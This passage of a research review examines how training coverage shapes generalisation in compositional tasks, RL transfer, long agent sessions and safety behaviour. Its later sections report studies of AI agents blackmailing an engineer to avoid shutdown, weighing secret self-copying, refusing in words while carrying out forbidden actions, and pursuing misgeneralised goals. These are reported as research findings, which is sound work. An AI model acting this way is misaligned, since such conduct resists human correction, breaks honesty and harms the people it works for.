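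Covering only the individual values was far from enough. In one comparison at a fixed budget, success on held-out tasks was 0.8% after training on four tasks, 24% after eight and 82% after sixteen. Error on familiar tasks was almost the same in all three cases, so an ordinary test on those tasks would not have revealed the difference. Among robots trained on the same number of tasks, performance on a held-out task was generally better when more of its three pairs of values had appeared in training.

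Wang and colleagues also asked whether the failing robots lacked the movements or were choosing the wrong ones. They took a robot that had been trained on four of the 64 tasks and succeeded 0.4% of the time on the rest, then gave it one more demonstration of each of the 64. Its success rate on the tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%. This is not a score on unseen combinations, because the robot had by then seen each of those tasks once. But training from scratch on the same total amount of data did much worse, which suggests that the robot already had the movements but couldn't connect new instructions to them.

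Which pairs matter depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right first move depended on a later part of the instruction. With the number of training tasks fixed at 12, covering fewer pairs of first object and second container lowered success on held-out tasks and made the robot put both objects in the same container more often.

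These results come from short simulated tasks with few values, and Wang and colleagues expect longer tasks to need coverage of triples or larger combinations. Their one experiment with human demonstrations gave 11.7% success on the nine trained tasks and 13.0% on 18 new ones. The two rates are similar, but both are too low to provide much evidence.

### Position and neighbours in a chain

A chain of operations adds another thing to cover, namely where each operation occurs. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models on some sequences of six functions, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels, and tested them on other sequences of the same functions. They define module coverage as the extent to which each function appears in training at the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test.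 For one position, the shortfall is

Σ P_test(f) × log(P_test(f) / P_train(f)),

summed over the functions f, and the overall score averages this over positions. The score is zero when the frequencies match and becomes infinite if a function occurs at some position in the test but never there in training.

Accuracy fell steadily as this score rose, both for models trained only on final outputs and for models trained to produce every intermediate result. But the second type was nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length when training and test sequences came from one random split.

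The models trained only on final outputs had a more basic weakness. A new sequence can have the same overall function as one in training. For example, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first. These models reached 70–80% accuracy when every test sequence had such an equivalent in training, but their accuracy was close to zero when none did.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of real programs. Accuracy rose substantially if the training set included other programs that computed the same function, and only slightly otherwise. They could not control the length and structure of real programs, so they do not claim that this overlap in function is the only cause of the difference in accuracy.

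### Training data that a model builds from its own answers

When the harder combinations have no labels, a model can try to label them itself. In compositional self-improvement, the model solves the parts of a hard problem, a fixed rule or a model combines those answers into an answer to the whole problem, and the model trains on the combined answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can extend a model's range well beyond where it started, but that gaps in the labels it builds carry over to the model.

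Their clearest case involves command-line programs that chain several text-processing commands. The starting model had learned all 119 commands individually. The researchers then left 30 of them out of the multi-command training, while continuing to train the model on them individually. On chains of two to six commands, the model averaged 88% when every command had appeared in training chains, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The model knew the 30 commands well but had no training examples of how they behave in a chain.

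More accurate labels do not necessarily fill a gap in training coverage. In another task, the model had to find the length of the longest run of a repeated symbol. The rule labelled a long string by finding the longest run in each half and taking the larger length. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four. A filter can remove such wrong labels, but this leaves no examples where the joined string has a longer run than either half. Overall accuracy was high with or without the filter, but it fell almost to zero on strings where the joined run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

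In addition, by contrast, the model solved sums in which a carry crossed the boundary between two blocks of digits, even though the researchers had filtered such sums out of the training data. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model had learned carrying from cases inside the blocks and applied it at a new position. This would be an example of the reuse that k-coverage leaves out.

### Does scale help?

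*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes early evidence on model size from Qiu and colleagues, who studied translating sentences into formal queries in 2022. Fine-tuning larger pretrained models generally didn't improve results on new combinations, or made them worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but still not as well as smaller fine-tuned models.

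*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) takes the opposite view, but its claim comes with a coverage condition, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pruthi and colleagues list this condition among several related requirements that training include every module and sufficiently varied combinations of them. With that coverage, scale helps a model use evidence already in the data.

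In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image models while varying the amount of data and the range of combinations separately. A wider range of combinations made the models better at handling new ones, but more data alone did not. With enough variety, the models came to represent an image as a sum of separate contributions, such as one for shape and one for colour. The researchers prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. The pretrained models CLIP and DINO did better than chance but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

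### What reinforcement learning adds

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to compose skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and produced expressions with unfamiliar structures. It remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

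Results depend heavily on whether training includes any combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that practised pairs of mathematical skills separately, with no problem that needed both. They often exceeded 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases failed when a solution required the two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports on models that did practise combinations, in the form of two problems chained into one. The test used chains of three:

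| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained with chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

With chained training, the smallest model did about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model did without it, so in this experiment training on combinations could make up for a large difference in size.

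Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, examine this more precisely using string transformations. Models trained on chains of three operations succeeded on new chains of four. When the researchers withheld one operation from reinforcement learning, practising chains that contained it repaired the loss, but practising it alone did not. This matches what Shin and colleagues found with the 30 commands. Similarly, the paper's theory holds that a model can handle a new combination if training has shown each of the local connections it needs. Results were best when the initial fine-tuning on worked examples covered every operation within at least one chain and reinforcement learning then concentrated on chains absent from those examples.

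Part of their argument explains why reinforcement learning sometimes achieves nothing. Suppose a model takes a certain step in a share p of its attempts, and that attempts with the step succeed more often than attempts without it by a margin Δ. Among the successful attempts, the share with the step is then higher than p by

p(1 − p)Δ / (overall success rate).

Suppose a model takes a useful step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds half the time with the step and a tenth of the time without it (illustrative figures). The step then appears in 36% of successful attempts, so training reinforces it. If the model never takes the step, there is nothing to reinforce. Shin and colleagues observed this limit with chains of five string operations. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct answer, so it never earned a reward. It improved steadily after a short period of training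 on labels it had composed itself, even though only 77% of them were correct.

The same limit may explain why *Select and Improve* (2026) directly conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues, a tension the paper acknowledges. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those shorter chains, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual problems. A model that never chains two steps correctly is never rewarded for it, and models probably differ in how often they do it by chance.

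Reinforcement learning helped much less when training lacked one of the parts as well as the combination. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models were trained on basic operations on one-dimensional data and then had to build a k-d tree, which organises points in several dimensions. Building one requires splitting points along a chosen dimension, which the training did not include, and transfer was weak.

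## Trained tasks and the capabilities a job requires

The models that struggled to build k-d trees had never practised one of the required operations. Finding such a gap before deployment means comparing the job's requirements with what training covered. The two rarely match item for item, because developers usually describe training as a list of tasks, and one job duty can draw on several of those tasks or none.

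Suppose an energy supplier wants an agent to maintain its customer records. The developers take a pretrained language model and post-train it on three kinds of task: looking up a record to answer a question, changing one field in a record that is already open, and solving maths and programming problems. Each cell in the table below shows what practice one kind of task gave in one capability the job requires.

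| The job requires | Looking up answers in records | Changing a field in an open record | Maths and programming problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a customer's record | Yes | No | No | None |
| Changing an address | No | Yes | No | None |
| Finding a record, then changing it | First half only | Second half only | No | Missing combination |
| Deciding whether two records belong to one person | No | No | No | Missing skill |
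| Changing an address when the database times out | No | Only with a working database | No | Missing condition of use |
| Merging 300 pairs of duplicate records in one session | No | One change at a time | Long solutions, but no records | Missing length, as well as the skill above |

A row containing only "No" indicates a missing skill. For finding a record and then changing it, the agent has practised each step but never the two together, which is the kind of gap that k-coverage measures. In the time-out case, the agent knows how to make the change but has only done so under good conditions, and it now has to check whether the change went through before trying again. Even if the developers taught the agent to recognise and merge duplicates, merging 300 pairs in one session would still require far more consecutive steps than it had practised.

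The table only records practice, so a "Yes" may rest on a few easy examples, and a "No" doesn't prove that the agent will fail. Pre-training has no column because nobody could list everything in it. A model that has read a large share of the internet may already recognise that Liz Okafor and Elizabeth Okafor at the same address are probably one person. So when the trained tasks don't cover a capability, the agent lacks it only if nothing else the model has learned carries over. Being able to do the new task doesn't guarantee that the agent will do it safely.

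### Does training on maths and code help elsewhere?

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of transfer with reinforcement learning on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The results conflict, sometimes for the same model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on maths problems only. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, stayed about the same (69.2% before and 70.0% after). Another copy, trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, fell to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and 42.3% on IFEval.

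Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using the same base model and maths problems from the same collection. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, and they trained another copy of Qwen on 5,000 programming problems in addition to the maths.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
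|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The tool-use row matters most for the records agent. Training on the same maths problems lowered Qwen's tool-use score by 8.2 points and raised Gemma's by 9.3. Adding programming problems made Qwen better at planning and slightly worse at using tools. Qwen's instruction score also fell by 6.6 points, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a small rise. So whether training helps or harms another capability can depend on the base model and even on the details of the training run, and a developer can't predict it from the list of trained tasks.

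Supervised fine-tuning again did more damage than reinforcement learning in this experiment, cutting the tool-use score to 4.1% for Qwen and 9.3% for Gemma. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that, after maths-only training, reinforcement learning harmed other skills less than supervised fine-tuning did, but gains outside maths remained limited.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of maths, programming, and legal, financial and medical questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

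Results varied widely around these averages. Three of the 18 models lost more than 23 points each outside their training domains, while the other 15 gained about 1.3 points there on average. Still, 12 of the 18 lost accuracy outside their domains. Six of those 12 also lost accuracy inside them, so some of the losses may reflect poor training rather than a limit on transfer. The models also differed in their training methods and data.

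In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each, one copy on maths, one on programming and one on other subjects. The maths copy gained 3.1 points on maths and lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at programming but got worse at legal, financial and medical questions. When they repeated the maths training with a different 3-billion-parameter model, its average score outside maths rose by 1.4 points.

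Other experiments found clear transfer to maths. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model received post-training only on logic puzzles, and the share of very hard maths problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is strong evidence of transfer, though solving a problem once in 32 attempts is far from solving it reliably. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained only on games improved at algebra by 21.8%, despite doing poorly at the games themselves.

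Transfer in the other direction looks weaker. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that maths training helped with unseen maths problems of varying difficulty but barely affected programming or science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often harmed programming. The harm to programming conflicts with the gains that Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains improved maths, but logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

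*Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve maths problems by writing and running code. Its tool use carried over to questions in physics, biology and business. The subjects were new, but the training had already included tool calls. This suggests that the energy supplier's maths problems would be more likely to help its agent if solving them involved tools, although running code is quite different from editing a customer database.

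### Why the same training can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning on one set of problems makes some strategies more likely on other problems too. Let S be the strategies that training ends up favouring for a new problem, and V the strategies that actually work on it. In the idealised limit, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is

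P_after(V) = P_before(S and V) / P_before(S).

Suppose a model chooses strategy A in 50% of its attempts, B in 30% and C in 20%, and maths training favours A and B. C disappears, while A and B keep their relative frequencies and rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model now does better on a new task that only B can solve, because it chooses B more often. But it fails every attempt at a task that only C can solve, although it could do that task before.

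Supervised fine-tuning is riskier in this account because it strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. With reinforcement learning, the model keeps more of its original strategies, because training strengthens every one that works on the training problems.

Cheng and colleagues checked for such a change on 240 questions, using another language model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the new answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether training created these strategies or made rare ones common.

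Repeated attempts show the narrowing more directly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after maths training. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

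The theory is compatible with Qwen and Gemma moving in opposite directions on tool use, since they may have started with different preferences. But the analysis of strategies covered Qwen's answers to maths, science and programming questions, so it does not establish what went wrong with tool use.

### A controlled test with letters

In all these transfer studies, nobody knows exactly what the models saw in pre-training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters. Their main experiments used two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result, as in chain-of-thought reasoning.

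With two operations there are four possible chains. Zhao and colleagues varied which of them the training included and counted an attempt as correct only if both the written steps and the final answer were right:

| What the test required | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| The same chains as in training | 100% |
| A new chain of two familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A chain with one familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0% |
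| A chain of unfamiliar operations only | 0% |

The zeros in the last two rows are unsurprising, because a model can't learn what an operation's name means if the operation never appears in training. The result for the new chain of familiar operations is more informative. When training included every chain except the one that moves the first letter to the end twice, the model always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model following the most similar chain from its training.

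Scoring whole chains makes another result look worse than it was. Some models were trained to apply the two different operations in one order and then tested on the reverse order. They gave the right final answer every time but never the right intermediate step. The order doesn't affect the answer, so a model can reproduce the chain it learned in training and still finish correctly. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee users that the explanation above it is sound.

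Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Errors accumulating over a longer task can't explain the failures on three-letter strings. Small changes to a problem's wording, especially insertions, also lowered accuracy. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered accuracy more than changes to the rest of the instruction.

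The paper derives a bound on the average test error whose main term is 2BΔ. B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of inputs. Like the bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, it becomes uninformative when training and test inputs don't overlap. If the training strings have four letters and the test strings have three, the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it allows failure on new lengths but doesn't predict it.

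Their results apply most directly to models with very little variety in their training. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, so size alone did not fix the problem. Two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, showed the same trends after fine-tuning on the strings. They had answered at random before, so the task was new to them. But three chains of two operations are a narrow basis for generalising. Kong and colleagues trained on a wider range of string operations, and their models succeeded on new and longer chains.

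Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings lack the richness of ordinary language and that they could not measure what the large models had already learned. Their experiments show that a model can produce fluent step-by-step reasoning and still fail completely just outside its training data. The experiments don't show how far beyond its data a broadly trained model can generalize.

### How often is often enough?

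Coverage also depends on how often each kind of problem appears in the training data. Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of problems with different numbers of steps while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A larger share of one-step problems improved accuracy on those problems and lowered it on two-step problems. Adding about 15 examples of the missing chains per 100,000 training examples was enough for a model to start learning them quickly. Going from no examples to a few can therefore matter more than a large increase later.

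For large pretrained models, the evidence is less direct. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at maths, programming and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks directly. The paper's explanation is that maths, programming and science are common in pre-training data, so models already have the relevant knowledge and training on almost any reasoning task brings it out. This would also explain why training on puzzles and games helps with maths more than training on maths helps with puzzles.

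That explanation is plausible but unproven. The domains differ in other ways, such as how a problem looks on the page, and the comparison does not vary the frequency of one domain while holding the rest constant.

A model may be able to work out a new chain of operations from its parts, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as the supplier's internal code for a night-time tariff. Whether it learns such a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training data. If a fact appears on average once in every N pages, the chance that M randomly chosen pages never mention it is about e^(−M/N). With 10 million pages, a fact that appears once in 10 million pages has about a 37% chance of being absent, and one that appears once in a million has about a 0.005% chance. Even if the fact appears, one mention may not be enough for the model to learn it.

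For the records agent, the distinction changes which training gaps deserve attention. Training on general text gives the underlying model constant practice at recognising that two names refer to one person. But the tariff code may appear only in the company's own systems, so the agent has to look it up, however capable the model is.

### Errors that build up over length

An agent may have practised every operation needed to merge 300 pairs of duplicates, but the session can still go wrong. If each block of work succeeds independently with probability p, all n blocks succeed with probability p^n.

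| Success per block | All of 20 blocks | All of 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that merges a pair correctly 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of merging 300 pairs without a mistake, though it would look excellent in a test on single pairs. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the same few difficult sessions accounted for most errors, more sessions would finish without a mistake, and an agent that checked its own work could do better still.

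Long tasks are also a problem in reinforcement learning, because a model that never completes one never earns a reward. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this for tasks in which a fixed rule updates a state at every step, such as adding numbers to a running total. In this setting, the model can already solve short blocks some of the time, and a checker can confirm whether a guessed state is right.

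The method divides a long problem into blocks. The model guesses the state at the end of the first block until the checker confirms a guess, and the next block starts from that state. If the model gets each block right half the time, it would complete 20 blocks in a single run about once in a million attempts. When each block is checked before the next begins, it needs only about 40 guesses in total.

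The learner then trains several models in turn on selected blocks, with each model concentrating on the blocks that the previous ones got wrong, and combines the models by vote. This step is necessary because the short solutions have to be very accurate before they are chained together. The total error over L blocks is at most L times the error per block, so guaranteeing a total of no more than 25% over 20 blocks requires an error of no more than 1.25% on each. Finally, the combined model runs through the blocks in order, starting each block from its own answer to the previous one.

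Rajaraman and colleagues prove that how much of this training is needed depends on how often the original model succeeds on a short block. Without the division into blocks, it would depend on how often the model succeeds over the full length, which can be exponentially less often. They call this "coverage expansion", where "coverage" means the probability that the original model produces a correct solution, not what the training data contain.

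The theorem shows how to learn from long problems that the model can't yet solve. It doesn't guarantee success at lengths that training never included, because the learner receives full-length problems during training. The proof also assumes that the rule never changes, that the outcome of each step is certain, and that the current state contains everything relevant. Merging separate pairs of records nearly meets these assumptions, but a session violates the last one if the right decision depends on a customer's remark from 100 records earlier and the agent hasn't kept that remark in its notes.

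### Unfamiliar tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Some tests try to make the whole task unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, like small video games, that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all the environments. At its release in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, and measured a score of 62.7%.

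The March score was consistent with the view that models fail on tasks sufficiently unlike their training. The September score rules out a strong version of that view, in which models can't handle interactive tasks with hidden rules. It also shows that claims about what models can't do can go out of date quickly.

Neither score measures training coverage. The foundation keeps the test environments private, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other games with hidden rules. The test environments would then be new examples of a familiar task. Better general reasoning could produce the same improvement without such training. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the later model trained on.

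The harness also affects the score. On the same day, the foundation tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, and Astra scored 99.9%. The model and its training were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference can't be due to a training gap. A company whose records agent loses track of a long session should check what information the software passes to the model before blaming the training data.

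## Safe behaviour on tasks that safety training left out

A model can succeed at an unfamiliar task in a way its developers did not want. Researchers first demonstrated this in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe agents that stay competent outside their training distribution but pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

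### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent still navigated skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards gave the agent no evidence about which its developers wanted.

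The layout of the training levels varied a great deal, so the agent could handle obstacles in new levels. The coin's position never varied, so the same data covered the skill of getting past obstacles but not the goal of reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze game needed more variety, because the agent kept heading for the upper right corner, where the reward had been, until the reward could appear in quite a large region.

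Training data sometimes do not specify the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted it to pursue the colour or the shape.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models with a similar split. They fine-tuned a small model on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model learned to play each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, it almost always played Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The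 A and B questions differed only in their label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer B questions.

These models are artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues offer them only as proof that such failures are possible. Their mathematical analysis also suggests that a model's earlier behaviour matters because, when two ways of behaving earn the same reward in training, reinforcement learning favours whichever was more common at the start.

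### From conversation to action

Safety training uses demonstrations and feedback to teach a chat assistant behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. An agent built on the same model receives different inputs and can do far more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate this with a model that is about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model reads a description of the situation and answers whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice the same fact among lunch plans, emails and company files, and could then take almost any action on a computer. They argue that good answers to the questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave, and that current alignment training has the same weakness. They concede that this is still an open empirical question.

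The available experiments mostly support them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that a model refused in a text-only setting led to violations once it had tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that models behave much less safely when the input also contains a role description, instructions for using tools and tool specifications, as an agent's input normally does. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse in words and carry out the forbidden action in the same response. One model said it had to follow data protection rules but also queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings.

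Missing examples in safety training could explain such failures, but later training can also undo safe habits that a model already has. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on harmless agentic tasks, such as navigating websites, then carried out harmful ones. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models to search well gradually made their searches less safe. Correcting the reward by adding a penalty for harmful searches restored safety within 200 training steps, without any additional data.

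### Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this and considered three possible explanations: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training generalised badly, or the safety training left a gap.

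Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. The researchers think that in agentic tests the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AI systems, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story might do.

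They tested this idea by changing the AI's name in one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, although it still misbehaved often as Claude. This suggests that safe conduct was partly tied to a character the model had learned to play. They also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour even though the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

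These results support the diagnosis but do not rule out the other two explanations, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, and that even the model without the special documents became safer during it. This is evidence against the idea that the safety rewards were at fault. But because the reinforcement learning used tasks that target harmless behaviour, it hardly tests whether training for other skills did damage, as it did in the experiments on web navigation and search.

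### Better reasons and different situations

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They generated situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Training on these transcripts, which totalled 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), reduced the average misbehaviour rate on three tests only from 22% to 15%.

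The developers then generated new responses by instructing the model to act transparently, respect rules and defer to people on important decisions. These responses included the model's ethical reasons more often. The developers removed the instructions before training the new model on the responses. This training reduced the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, quite unlike the tests, a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Claude has no tools and faces no threat to itself.

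| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary responses (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, responses with better ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final rewriting of the responses | 19% |
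| Advice to users, with the final rewriting (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. But changing the situations was not enough. As the row without the final rewriting shows, the advice data barely helped unless Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. So for both kinds of situation, the quality of the responses accounted for most of the improvement.

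CoinRun suggests a reason. A transcript in which an AI carries on with its work fits many rules, including "don't blackmail people" and "finish the urgent task first". If the response also explains why blackmail would be wrong, fewer of these rules fit. In this sense, the explanation extends training coverage by adding evidence about the right behaviour without adding a new situation.

If a model has been trained on scenarios like those in a test, a good score on that test doesn't show that the model behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scenarios. In the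 controlled experiments, training on such scenarios also reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving results on a broader automated assessment.

A further experiment kept the users' requests the same but added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations. The tools were never useful for the request. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the resulting drop in misbehaviour substantial, but the results section describes a "small but significant" improvement in how quickly the model learned. The more modest wording seems safer. The researchers made both changes together, so the improvement may not be due to the tool definitions alone.

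In this study, Anthropic evaluated its own models, largely with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that other companies might get different results. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say that a score of zero on their tests does not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

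### Why safe conduct may be harder to learn than the task

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the difficulty is inherent in safety itself. In their view, the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the quickest way does. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast the right answer can change as the task changes:

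Lip(f) = the largest possible value of |f(Q₁) − f(Q₂)| / |Q₁ − Q₂|,

over all pairs of different tasks Q₁ and Q₂. If two tasks differ by 0.1 and their right answers differ by 0.5, the constant is at least 5.

When the Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is large, gaps between training tasks allow larger errors. Suppose the training tasks lie a distance h apart on a line, and the learner handles a new task between them by copying the answer to the nearest one. Its error is at most Lip(f) × h/2. If the constant is ten times larger, the training tasks must be ten times closer together to keep the same bound. If tasks vary in two dimensions, this requires about 100 times as many training tasks.

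Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple control problem. At each step, a system's state x changes to Ax + Bu + Dw, where u is the agent's action and w is an outside disturbance. The agent tries to keep the penalty Qx² + Ru² low over time. Each task is a different value of Q, which sets how much it matters to keep x near zero. An ordinary controller minimises the expected penalty, while a safe one minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances allowed. Both choose u = K(Q)x, so the agent has to learn how K depends on Q. In the general version, A, B, D, Q, R and K are matrices.

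Under certain conditions on these matrices, the theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_ordinary).

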